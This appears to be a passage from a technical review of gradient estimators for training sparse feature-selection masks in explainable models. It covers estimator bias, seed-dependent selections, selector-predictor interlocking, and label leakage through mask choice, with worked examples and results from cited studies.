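so this gate opens as long as the other is open less than 80% of the time. If both start at the same p, the exact gradient moves them together to p = 0.8 and leaves them there, with an average cost of 0.36. This balance is unstable. Near it, any difference between the two gates doubles about every 270 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, until one gate is open and the other closed.

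This loss is linear in each gate, so straight-through and ReinMax are unbiased, but their noise still breaks the tie. If both gates are at p = 0.5 and a draw opens only the first, the straight-through gradient, including the penalty, is −0.2 for the first gate and +0.05 for the second. The update therefore makes the first gate more likely to open and the second less likely. The opposite draw is equally likely and favors the second gate, so the selected feature depends on the random seed.

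The plain score-function estimator is an exception because it keeps two gates with equal probabilities equal on every draw. If exactly one gate is open, the loss is 0 and so is the estimate for both gates. If both are closed, both get the same estimate. If we subtract a baseline of 0.25 (the average loss at p = 0.5), a draw with one open gate gives an estimate of −0.125 for the open gate and +0.125 for the closed one. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it creates the noise that determines which gate is selected.

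Research on reinforcement learning has found related effects of baselines. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares two baselines that lie equally far above and below the one with the lowest variance. Both give gradients with the same variance, but the learning curves are quite different. With the smaller baseline, the learner tends to repeat whatever it has just tried, which the paper calls committal behavior. With the larger one, it tends to switch to something else. These baselines are for rewards, so a small one corresponds to a large baseline for a loss. The paper also proves that natural policy gradient can end at a suboptimal choice when trained with the lowest-variance baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) develops the idea with a measure of how strongly an algorithm commits to a choice it keeps sampling. Natural policy gradient takes more aggressive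 steps than the plain gradient descent assumed here, so these results apply to gates only by analogy.

A random seed can also make training settle on the worse of two similar features. Suppose the second feature removes only 95% of the loss, so the loss is (1 − z₁)(1 − 0.95z₂). The best mask contains the first feature alone, with a loss plus penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the second alone. But once the second gate is open, opening the first lowers the loss by only 0.05 and adds a penalty of 0.2, so the exact gradient would keep the better feature out.

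On real data, the selected features can vary substantially between training runs. In *You Only Train Once*, Chopard, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) trained a model to select 64 of 10,000 genes to distinguish cell types in the mouse visual cortex. The model used the same gates for all cells and was trained with a straight-through gradient. Across three random seeds, the average Jaccard index between two selections, which is the number of shared genes divided by the number of genes in either selection, was 0.329. Two runs therefore shared about 32 of their 64 genes, although Chopard and colleagues interpret the index as meaning that they shared one third. Two random selections would share fewer than one gene on average. Accuracy hardly changed between runs, with an F1 score of 90.6% and a standard deviation of 0.9 points on the task with the fewest cell types.

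Chopard and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy among correlated genes. As evidence, they report that the genes chosen in all three runs included far more known marker genes than chance would predict, and that all three selections were linked to much the same biological processes. Their explanation is plausible, but the seeds also changed the split between training and test data, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from noise in training and how much from the different data.

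A feature may be missing from an explanation only because training selected a redundant copy of it. Training with several seeds and comparing the masks would reveal many such cases, but not a bias that pushes every run toward the same copy.

### Predictors that differ only between the hard masks

Bias of this second kind comes from how the predictor behaves for gate values that never occur in a hard mask. For example, the saturating loss ln(1 + e^(−6z)) and the straight line 0.693 − 0.691z are equal at z = 0 and z = 1, the only values in a hard mask. At λ = 1, the gate should close for both. ReinMax closes it for the straight line but opens it for the saturating loss, so two predictors that agree on every hard mask can produce different explanations.

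A small detail of the code can change which features are selected. For a gate of 0 or 1, z² equals z, so multiplying a word's vector by its gate twice gives the same output as multiplying once. But the slope at 0 disappears and the slope at 1 doubles. A loss of 1 − z becomes 1 − z², and straight-through then closes a gate that it would otherwise have opened from any starting point.

Score-function estimators use only the loss on hard masks, so they give both predictors identical gradients on the same draws. REBAR's gradients for the two predictors differ only in their noise.

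Slope-based estimators differ in how much they rely on the loss between hard masks. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) points out that Gumbel-softmax needs the loss to be defined and differentiable everywhere between them. Paulus and colleagues note that straight-through estimators need slopes only at the hard masks themselves, but have not been shown to be unbiased for the gradient of any loss. Gumbel-softmax does minimize a definite loss, though not the intended one. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) considers the bias especially problematic when the objective is defined only for discrete outputs, because soft values then have no meaningful loss.

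How an estimator weights the in-between values matters as much as whether it uses them. Andriyash and colleagues also propose a soft gate that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the random number u increases. Its average loss differs from that of a hard gate by

$$\frac1\alpha\left[\int_0^1 f(s)\,ds-\frac{f(0)+f(1)}2\right],$$

where α is the steepness of the line. The bracket is zero for the straight-line loss and −0.211 for the saturating one, so with α = 2 and p = 0.5 the relaxed loss would be 0.24 instead of 0.35. For a single gate, however, the gradient is still exact, because the estimator gives equal weight to every slope between 0 and 1. Straight-through and ReinMax have only the slopes at the two ends. Wang and Bui conclude that ReinMax's straight line between those slopes is, in a sense, the best practical guess without further information.

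A direct check after training is to flip one gate at a time, run the predictor on the resulting hard mask, and compare the change in loss with λ. This takes one run per gate and would expose the mistakes in the one-gate examples, whichever estimator caused them. It would not find the better of two near-copies, since that requires flipping two gates at once.

### What changes when the predictor is still learning

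The thresholds of 0.45, 1.507 and 0.25 hold for a single gate with a fixed predictor and the average gradient. With several gates, each gate's slopes and true saving are averaged over the other gates' states, so its thresholds change as the other gates open and close. Straight-through and ReinMax may then no longer agree from a start of 0.5, because they move the other gates to different probabilities.

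Joint training also changes the loss. Suppose the predictor becomes more confident, and its logit for "wonderful" grows from 2.2 times the gate to 6 times the gate. The word's true saving rises only from 0.588 to 0.691, but ReinMax's estimate rises from 0.66 to 1.51. At λ = 0.8, the gate should stay closed because the true saving is always below λ. ReinMax would first close the gate and later push it open, mainly because the loss had become more curved.

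A bigger concern is that the predictor overfits to the features the selector already picks, which reinforces the selection even if it is poor. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this interlocking. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) adds that a better selection can have a higher loss because the predictor hasn't been trained on it.

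For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the mask probabilities. If the predictor always adapts fully to the selector, the loss becomes the minimum of many such linear functions, which is concave. Minimizing a concave function tends to push the selector to an extreme where it always picks the same mask, and there can be many such extremes with different losses. Even an exact gradient would lead to one of them, depending on where training starts.

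For the two identical features, this makes the initial random choice between them harder to reverse. With a fixed predictor, closing the first gate makes the second worth opening again. But a predictor trained for thousands of steps on only the first feature may be unable to use the second, so opening the second gate would no longer reduce the prediction loss. Early gradient noise can therefore have a lasting effect on the explanation, even if the gradient later becomes very accurate.

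Freezing the predictor or training it on masks that don't depend on the selector prevents interlocking. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* instead adds a second predictor that receives softly weighted features, and penalizes the gap between the two predictors. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that earlier remedies only reduce the problem. They train the selector and predictor separately and use a genetic algorithm, which searches by varying and recombining candidate solutions. They report better results than several leading methods on one artificial and one real-world benchmark.

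## What have experiments found when the estimator is changed?

The errors described in the previous section come from examples with one or two gates. Training the same selector and predictor with several estimators can show how much these errors matter in a full model. Senetaire and colleagues did this with three estimators on images. *Hide-and-Seek* (Tagaris and Stafylopatis, 2020) compared four gradients for randomly sampled masks and also tried masks without sampling. (This method is unrelated to Ellinson and colleagues' Hide&Seek.) *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and hard masks inside a language model.

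A change of estimator can affect the accuracy of the predictions, the number of selected features, their relevance, and whether another training run would select the same ones. None of the three comparisons measured all four:

| Comparison | Training runs | Accuracy | Number selected | Relevance | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senetaire and colleagues | 5 in the main experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes, by image half | No |
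| Tagaris and Stafylopatis | 10 per estimator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Arora and colleagues | 3 for the main version | Yes | Fixed in advance | No | No |

### REINFORCE, Gumbel-softmax and REBAR on the same images

Senetaire and colleagues built a data set of images that each show a handwritten digit next to a piece of clothing, in random order. The label is the digit, so every pixel selected from the clothing half counts as an error. The selector has a separate gate for each of the 1,568 pixels, and a penalty λ between 0.1 and 10 controls how many open.

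They trained this model with plain REINFORCE, Gumbel-softmax and REBAR. They repeated the comparison with three ways of handling removed pixels: zeros, zeros with a predictor trained on random masks (as in REAL-X), and random draws from a model of the data. With seven values of λ, this made 63 combinations. They plotted the results as curves and concluded that the three estimators gave similar accuracy and similar selections. The estimators differed mainly in the number of pixels selected at a given λ.

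This fits the one-gate examples, where bias acted like a change in the penalty. But when the removed pixels are set to zero, REINFORCE and REBAR are both unbiased, so any difference between them would have to come from noise, which can slow training or lead it to a different solution.

The three estimators may have selected different pixels despite their similar selection scores, because the test checks only which half of the image each pixel comes from. A selector that traces the digit's outline and one that picks a few pixels from its middle would both score perfectly. Random selection puts half of its pixels on the correct side.

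The set-up also helps REINFORCE, because Senetaire and colleagues used ten sampled masks per image in all their experiments, which reduces noise. The networks were small enough to make this practical. The random draws further complicate the comparison because they require hard masks, so the "Gumbel-softmax" in that part of the experiment was its straight-through version.

### Why the selection rates must match

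If two estimators select different numbers of features at the same λ, a comparison at that λ mostly measures the effect of the number. Dai and Goebel provide a good measure of how large this effect can be. They trained vision transformers of three sizes to classify small photographs into ten categories from a selected share of 196 image patches. All the models used straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and each figure is an average over ten runs:

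| Target share of patches | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.5% | 70.3% | 63.4% |
| 15% | 96.4% | 88.9% | 79.7% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 87.9% |
| 45% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 93.5% |
| Full image | 98.4% | 98.1% | 96.8% |

If one estimator kept 5% of the patches and another kept 15% at the same λ, the small model's accuracy would differ by 16 points even if the estimators were otherwise equally good.

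Senetaire and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the original versions of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X. INVASE selected very few pixels even at the lowest penalties, so they had no results for it at the other methods' selection rates. They therefore fixed the selection rate in their main experiments.

Dai and Goebel's penalty, the squared gap between the number of selected patches and a target, makes the selection rate much easier to control. With a target of 15%, they varied the penalty's weight by a factor of 500. The medium model kept between 14.1% and 14.9% of the patches at every weight, and the small model kept between 13.2% and 15.6%. The large model kept 18.5% at the lowest weight and between 15% and 16% at the others.

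This penalty has another advantage when the gradient is biased. It counts the sampled gates, so its gradient passes through the same soft slopes as the gradient of the prediction loss. If the estimator doubles a gate's slope, both gradients double and their balance stays the same. With an exactly computed penalty λp, only the prediction gradient would double. Neither penalty removes the errors caused by curvature in the prediction loss.

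The advantage matters because Dai and Goebel's temperature starts high, falling exponentially from 5 to 0.1 and staying above 1 for the first 41% of training. At τ = 5, the average soft slope is about 0.05 for a gate with p = 0.5 or p = 0.1, and 0.04 for one with p = 0.01. For a linear loss, the exact slopes are p(1−p), or 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, so the gradient is five times too small at p = 0.5 and four times too large at p = 0.01. Dai and Goebel did not test other schedules, so the effect on the final masks is unknown.

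Paranjape and colleagues changed the sparsity term and kept the estimator, Gumbel-softmax, the same. At test time, every version kept the same fixed share of sentences, so the explanations did not differ in length either. The scores below measure the overlap with passages that human annotators had marked (token-level F1, higher is better):

| Sparsity term during training | Film reviews | Fact checking | Beer reviews |
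|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 35.7 | 48.2 |
| Charge for every open gate | 23.5 | 40.9 | 28.6 |
| Charge only above a target | 22.8 | 41.6 | 49.3 |
| Pull towards a target probability | 27.5 | 42.7 | 53.1 |

On beer reviews, changing the sparsity penalty alone changed the overlap by almost 25 points, while most of SIMPLE's leads over I-MLE on ten-word beer explanations were within the spread between runs. When a study changes the estimator and the penalty together, as the HardKuma comparison did, it is therefore easy to mistake an effect of the penalty for an effect of the estimator.

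### When REINFORCE fails to train

Paranjape and colleagues first tried REINFORCE, as Lei and colleagues had done. They found it "quite unstable", with results that varied a lot, and switched to Gumbel-softmax. They give no figures for the REINFORCE runs.

Tagaris and Stafylopatis trained a selector and a classifier together on CIFAR-10, the ten-category photograph dataset that Dai and Goebel also used, but kept the images at their original 32 by 32 pixels. They trained ten models from scratch with each estimator. They counted a run as near-optimal if the mask hid at least 90% of the pixels and the classifier kept at least 90% of its full-image accuracy.

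| Mask and gradient | Near-optimal runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Sampled, straight-through with the factor p(1−p) | 4 |
| Sampled, straight-through without the factor | 1 |
| Sampled, slope annealing | 2 |
| Sampled, REINFORCE | 0 |
| Not sampled, gate open if p is at least 0.5, straight-through | 1 |

Slope annealing is a straight-through method that makes the logistic function steeper during training, so the gdie probabilities gradually move toward 0 or 1. The figure in the table is for a slope that grows by 50% per pass through the data. Tagaris and Stafylopatis also tried four other growth rates. The slowest and the fastest produced no near-optimal runs in this comparison, although the slowest produced the best CIFAR-10 model overall.

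They call straight-through with the factor p(1−p) marginally the best estimator for sampled masks, but ten runs are too few to be sure. If both straight-through versions were equally good, a split in near-optimal runs at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen about 30% of the time. The 4 to 0 split against REINFORCE is stronger evidence, because a difference that large would happen about 9% of the time if the two estimators were equally good. Pretraining the selector to reconstruct images raised the number of near-optimal runs without sampling from 1 to 4, which is almost as much difference as the largest change of estimator made.

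Most of the other runs failed in a similar way. Many models hid only 10% to 30% of the pixels and still lost 20% to 30% of their accuracy. (Tagaris and Stafylopatis swap these two ranges in their paper, as their explanation of the losses shows.) They suspect that these selectors hid a few crucial pixels early on and could not recover. The best models from the two straight-through versions and slope annealing all hid about the same share of pixels, so the estimator seems to have mainly affected how often training escaped a poor solution.

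Sampling also changed the balance between accuracy and sparsity. When the failed runs are excluded, models with sampled masks kept 88% of the full-image accuracy and hid 65% of the pixels on average, while models without sampling kept 86% and hid 80%. Neither is clearly better, because the models with sampled masks were slightly more accurate but left far more pixels visible.

Tagaris and Stafylopatis also multiply the share of accuracy kept by the share of pixels hidden to get a combined score, and report an average of 0.82 with sampling and 0.79 without. The 0.82 can't be right. No model kept more than 98% of its accuracy, so each model's score must be lower than its share of hidden pixels, which averaged 0.65.

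Random sampling did prevent one kind of failure. When the sparsity weight was fixed, some selectors without sampling hid the same pixels in every image and stopped improving, which never happened with sampled masks. Tagaris and Stafylopatis solved this problem by starting with the classification loss alone and increasing the sparsity weight whenever that loss stopped changing.

These models are all small and date from 2020, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The best CIFAR-10 model kept 96% of its accuracy with 96% of the pixels hidden, leaving about 39 visible. Tagaris and Stafylopatis did not test whether those pixels were the relevant ones.

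REINFORCE failed in two studies but did as well as the alternatives in Senetaire and colleagues' experiment. The number of gates can't explain the difference, because Senetaire and colleagues had more gates than Tagaris and Stafylopatis. A more likely explanation is that they used ten masks per image. In the pixel-selection tests by Wijk and colleagues, the score function was the worst method with one mask and the best with 32. But the three studies also differ in their networks, data and penalties, and none of them varied the number of masks alone.

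### Soft and hard masks inside a language model

Arora and colleagues put gates on a trained language model's internal components, rather than on its input, to find which components produce a particular behavior. The components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's representation separately.

These masks differ from input masks in several ways. A closed gate replaces a component's output with the output it had on a second prompt, which is slightly different and has another correct answer. In one task, the first prompt is a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the next word should be "Mary", and the second prompt changes the names. A gate of 0.3 mixes 30% of the component's current output with 70% of the replacement. All the prompts for a task share one set of gates, so there is no selector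 network. The language model is frozen, so it can't adapt to the masks.

At each training step, Arora and colleagues draw a budget k at random. Every component i has a score sᵢ, and its gate is

$$m_i=\sigma(s_i+c),\qquad \text{with } c \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i m_i=k .$$

With scores of 1, 0 and −1 and a budget of 1, c is −0.8 and the gates are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. Raising the budget to 2 changes c to 0.8 and the gates to 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45. A larger budget increases every gate but keeps their order, so the same ranking works for masks of any size. The method has no sparsity penalty, so λ does not have to be matched between estimators.

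The gates have ordinary derivatives, so the method needs no gradient estimator. Its gradient for a score is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}=m_i(1-m_i)\,(a_i-\bar a),$$

where aᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to gate i, and ā is the average slope, weighted by m(1−m). In the example with a budget of 1, suppose the slopes are −0.2, −0.5 and −0.1. The gradients are then +0.022, −0.045 and +0.023, so gradient descent raises the second component's score and lowers the other two. The factor m(1−m) concentrates training on components near the cutoff, whose place in the mask is still uncertain.

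For comparison, Arora and colleagues also trained with hard masks that keep exactly the k highest-scoring components. One version uses the soft mask's gradient in the backward pass. Another passes the slopes aᵢ directly to the scores, a method they call an identity straight-through estimator. This corresponds to the version without the factor p(1−p) in Tagaris and Stafylopatis's experiment.

They tested the variants on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has twelve combinations of a task and a language model. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, always with hard gates, and measures how much higher the model still scores the correct answer than the other prompt's answer. This gap is scaled to be 0 when all the components are replaced and 1 for the intact model. The final score is the area under the curve of the scaled gap against the share of components kept. A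 random ranking scores about 0.25. Good rankings can score above 1, because replacing components that work against the correct answer makes the gap larger than in the intact model.

These are the validation scores, with the optimizer (SGD or Adam) in brackets. The last column is for a finer version of the benchmark with gates on the connections between components:

| Mask and gradient | Components, average | Names task, Qwen | Subtraction, Llama | Connections, average |
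|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, own gradient (Adam) | 2.06 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 6.59 |
| Hard, soft mask's gradient (Adam) | 1.96 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 6.88 |
| Soft, own gradient (SGD) | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.37 | 6.36 |
| Hard, identity gradient (SGD) | 1.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.73 |
| Hard, identity gradient, Gumbel noise (SGD) | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.19 | – |

The identity gradient's average is low mostly because it did no better than a random ranking on two of the twelve combinations. Without those two, its gap to the soft mask with the same optimizer shrinks from 0.30 to 0.11.

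The failures also depend on details largely unrelated to the gradient. When Arora and colleagues drew small budgets more often during training, the identity gradient recovered on both tasks, reaching 1.52 and 1.22. But the hard mask with the soft mask's gradient, which had worked well before, fell to 0.25 on the names task with Qwen. Adding Gumbel noise to the scores also helped the identity gradient recover on both tasks, though it lowered the overall average. Hard masks thus seem to risk occasional complete failure, which an average over tasks can easily hide.

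The soft mask's lead over the hard mask with the soft gradient is less certain. Most of the 0.10 difference comes from two sets of multiple-choice questions on Llama. On one set, the soft mask scored 2.96 and the hard mask 2.26. Arora and colleagues ran the soft version with three random seeds on the test data, and this task had by far the largest spread. The main run scored 2.99 and the other two averaged about 2.26, so much of the soft mask's lead on this task may be luck.

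When the gates were on connections rather than whole components, both kinds of hard mask outscored the soft mask with the same optimizer. So Arora and colleagues' conclusion that soft masks work best in both the forward and backward passes holds only for their tests on whole components. Training the soft version for ten times as many steps raised its component score from 2.06 to 2.30, a larger change than switching between soft and hard masks made.

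Arora and colleagues also compared their method with hard concrete gates, which scored 0.44 lower on the test data. Each hard concrete mask had been trained for a single sparsity level, although the benchmark tests many mask sizes. When they trained a separate mask for each of many levels and combined the results, the gap fell to 0.21. So about half of the original gap came from training at a single sparsity level rather than from the type of gate. Training the separate masks took about 50 times as much computation as their own method.

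### Do repeated runs select the same features?

Dai and Goebel trained every model with ten random seeds, which shows how much the results vary when the estimator stays the same. They also trained the two smaller models with help from a large one, the teacher, which had already learned to select patches. The student learned to match both the teacher's selections and its predictions. The table gives the average accuracy on the ten-category photographs and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points:

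| Training | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Full image, no selection | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 96.8 ± 0.2 |
| 15% of patches, no teacher | 88.9 ± 1.9 | 79.7 ± 5.4 |
| 15% of patches, with a teacher | 96.8 ± 0.6 | 93.6 ± 0.3 |

Learning to select patches made the small model's accuracy vary 27 times as much between runs. Training with a teacher removed nearly all of this variation, with the same estimator and temperature schedule. The instability therefore came mainly from the difficulty of training the selector and predictor together.

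Further tests suggest that the selector is the small model's weak part. The small model reached 79.7% accuracy without a teacher, 93.0% when it imitated only the teacher's selections, and 65% when it imitated only the teacher's predictions. With a teacher of its own size, it reached 82%, so most of the gain came from what the large model had learned rather than from having a fixed target.

Selection was much easier on film reviews. Without a teacher, the smallest language model was 86.3% accurate with about 10% of the text and 87.7% accurate with all of it, and both figures varied by less than a percentage point between runs. A difficult task with a small model would therefore test an estimator better than an easy task, where almost any method might succeed.

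In all these experiments, the share of patches or words selected varied by less than one percentage point between runs. But two runs can both keep 15% of the patches without having any in common, and Dai and Goebel do not measure this overlap. They reject agreement with human annotations as an objective measure of quality, because a model may rely on patterns that people would consider irrelevant. If a hospital's name predicts a cancer diagnosis in biased data, an explanation that reveals this is useful. This is a reasonable objection to scoring explanations by human agreement, but measuring overlap between runs needs no annotations.

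A shared teacher should also increase the overlap, since all the students imitate the same selections. But the teacher came from a single training run, so every student would copy any arbitrary choice it made between redundant patches. High overlap between the students would then be little help in identifying which patches are the best evidence.

Arora and colleagues report one measure of overlap between masks, for two older baseline methods. For each task, they trained separate masks with different sparsity settings and checked how much of each smaller mask was also in the larger ones. The average was 90% for hard concrete gates and 97% for a simpler soft mask whose temperature falls during training. Some of this overlap is due to chance, because a mask that keeps most of the components will contain most of any smaller mask. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the random seed, because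 the sparsity settings varied too.

For their own method, they report only how the scores varied. Over three seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.04, about 2% of its value. Runs with similar scores can still select different features. The gene-selection models of Chopard and colleagues had almost the same accuracy in every run, but any two of them shared only about half of their selected genes.

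None of these experiments includes ReinMax. The evidence for it comes from other tasks, mainly generative models of images, where it often did better than straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Dai and Goebel's model would be a good model for testing it because it already uses hard masks and a straight-through gradient. The test would require removing the temperature schedule and changing how the students learn the teacher's selections. They currently match soft Gumbel samples, which ReinMax does not produce. They could instead match the probabilities that the teacher's gates open, but both versions should then do so to keep the training signal the same.

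## Can a mask give away the answer instead of showing the evidence?

Most of the experiments so far evaluated a mask by the predictor's accuracy and the number of open gates. A mask can do well on both without selecting any evidence, because the selector processes the whole input before choosing. If the selector can infer the label, it can pass the label to the predictor through its choice of features. Researchers call this label leakage, or encoding.

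### A code that beats the evidence

Take images of two equally common classes, A and B. Two corner pixels are white in every image, so they carry no information about the class. Removed pixels turn black. The real evidence is a group of ten pixels in the middle, and the predictor needs all ten. But the selector can keep corner pixel 1 for class A and corner pixel 2 for class B, and the predictor can learn to read the class from which pixel survives. At λ = 0.05, the options compare as follows:

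| What the mask keeps | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The ten pixels of real evidence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corner pixel 1 for A, corner pixel 2 for B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If every mask must keep exactly one pixel, the code already has zero prediction loss, so nothing can do better. If the loss instead penalizes kept pixels, a code that keeps no pixels for one of the two classes has an even lower total loss, 0.025.

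A better gradient estimator doesn't prevent this, because the objective itself rewards the code. The code can also develop during training from a small chance imbalance. Suppose the selector keeps pixel 1 in 55% of class-A images and 45% of class-B images, and pixel 2 in the rest. A predictor trained on these masks gives A a probability of 0.55 when pixel 1 is kept. For a class-A image, the loss is then 0.60 with pixel 1 and 0.80 with pixel 2, so the exact gradient makes pixel 1 more likely for class A. When the split reaches 80% to 20%, the gap between the two losses has grown from 0.20 to 1.39.

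Jethani and colleagues prove the general result for selectors and predictors trained together. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. If the label is uncertain, the mask can encode the probability of each class instead. With 784 pixels, there are 307,721 masks that keep at most two, and each can stand for a different prediction. L2X learned such a code when they trained it to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and it classified the ten digits with 96.0% accuracy.

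### What a half-open gate can pass on

A soft mask can also give away the answer through the values of its gates. Suppose the selector sets the gate of one white pixel to 0.2 for class A and 0.3 for class B. If the predictor receives the pixel multiplied by its gate, it can determine the class from the pixel's brightness. The penalty is only 0.25λ on average, and an explanation that lists only pixels with gates above 0.5 would be empty.

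The same problem affects other numerical explanations. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network trained to output a separate linear model for each input could hide the label in the coefficients. Straight-through estimators prevent the label from being hidden in fractional gate values, because the predictor only receives gates of 0 or 1, but the pattern of the mask can still encode it.

### The feature that decides and disappears

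Some features matter because they determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to include and then leave troponin out of the explanation. The predictor can still infer the result from which image it receives.

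Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, illustrate this with three coin flips, a, b and c. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The table gives the average prediction loss for three ways of selecting features, using one predictor trained together with the selector and another trained on random masks.

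| What the mask keeps | Trained with the selector | Trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0.325 | 0.441 |
| c and a if c = 1, c and b if c = 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

With joint training, adding c to the mask never lowers the loss, so any penalty keeps it out, even though c affects every prediction.

Ellinson and colleagues prove a related result for what they call switch features, which matter only through the range their value falls in, such as positive or negative. The selector can keep the feature when it is negative and remove it when it is positive, and the predictor learns to treat a missing value as positive. If both signs are equally common, the feature is missing from half of the explanations without lowering accuracy. In their three artificial data sets with such a feature, INVASE selected it about 51% of the time and L2X about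 58%. Adding it back by hand would raise the share of relevant features that INVASE found from between 83% and 90% to at least 99.8%. With a million training examples instead of 10,000, INVASE still found only 84% to 90% of the relevant features.

There is some evidence that a better gradient makes this kind of leakage worse. Jethani and colleagues also trained BASE-X, a version of REAL-X whose predictor learns together with the selector. BASE-X resembles INVASE but uses REBAR instead of a noisier score-function gradient. On three similar data sets, BASE-X selected the switch feature 25% to 35% of the time, while INVASE selected it 38% to 47% of the time, even though BASE-X's penalty was never higher than INVASE's. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's occasional correct selections to incomplete training.

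### When exactly does a selection leak?

Puli and colleagues define encoding by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability of the label given the values of the kept features, S. The other also takes into account that the selector chose S. The explanation is encoding if, for some masks that actually occur,

$$P(y\mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S)\;\neq\;P(y\mid x_S).$$

In the coin example, if the mask keeps only a, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If we didn't know why the selector chose a, the probability would be 0.7.

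Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, use the same comparison to define label leakage. They add feature leakage, where the choice of mask reveals the values of removed features. They prove that a selector avoids both if and only if the probability of each mask depends only on the features it keeps:

$$P(z\mid x)=P(z\mid x')\quad\text{whenever } x \text{ and } x' \text{ agree on every feature that } z \text{ keeps.}$$

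This condition rules out many explanations that seem sensible. Suppose 100 reviews contain "wonderful", and 20 of them are negative and say "not wonderful". A selector keeps only "wonderful" in the 80 positive reviews and only "not" in the 20 negative ones. Anyone who knows this rule can be certain that a review reduced to "wonderful" is positive, but the word alone supports a probability of 0.8. Even a mask that keeps exactly the inked pixels of a digit leaks, because it reveals that all the other pixels are blank.

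Leakage in the formal sense is a matter of degree, and some cases are less misleading than a corner pixel. Puli and colleagues measure it by the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the kept values. This is zero only if there is no encoding. For the coin mask that keeps a, it is 0.10, compared with 0.69 for complete information about a fair coin flip.

### Training the predictor on random masks

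REAL-X trains its predictor on masks drawn by coin flips, so the predictor cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector picks. The selector then has to pick features whose values help this predictor.

Jethani and colleagues use a second predictor, trained in the same way, to evaluate masks from any method. They call it EVAL-X. Training a new predictor on the selector's own masks would not expose a code, because the new predictor could learn the code too. These are the results on handwritten digits, where a classifier given the full image reached 97.8%:

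| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X and REAL-X use the same gradient estimator, so the 30-point gap between them under EVAL-X comes from how the predictor was trained.

The pattern was similar for chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. With EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%, little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

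In the tests with a switch feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time. It also made more wrong selections, up to 10.7% against 1.3% for INVASE on the same data.

Random masks keep far more features than sparse ones, which is a weakness of training the predictor on them. With 784 pixels, a random mask keeps 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor will practically never have trained on a mask that keeps only 20. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that this is why REAL-X predicts less accurately than other methods. It also makes the EVAL-X scores for sparse image masks less certain, though 11.4% for a single pixel is entirely plausible. For data with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for each possible mask. EVAL-X scored the selections slightly too low, but on all three data sets it agreed with the separate models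 about which scored best.

A second weakness is that the selector can still cherry-pick. Puli and colleagues describe a review in which the writer's day was "terrible" and the film was "not great". A selector that has identified the review as negative from the full text can keep only "terrible", because it is the stronger negative word, even though it doesn't describe the film. The selector and predictor don't need a private code for this, since any predictor would treat "terrible" as negative.

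The coin example shows the same problem. With a predictor trained on random masks, adding c to a mask that keeps only a or b lowers the loss by 0.116, from 0.441 to 0.325. When λ is between 0.116 and 0.252, the best mask for REAL-X therefore keeps a or b and omits c. Its remedy favors including the deciding feature only if λ is low enough. This may be why REAL-X did so well in the tests above, where λ was 0.05 or 0.1.

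Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. But when a limit on the number of features makes that score unattainable, an encoding explanation can score higher than a non-encoding one. They propose STRIPE-X, a score that builds on their measure of encoding and always ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in explanations that large language models had written for the sentiment of film reviews.

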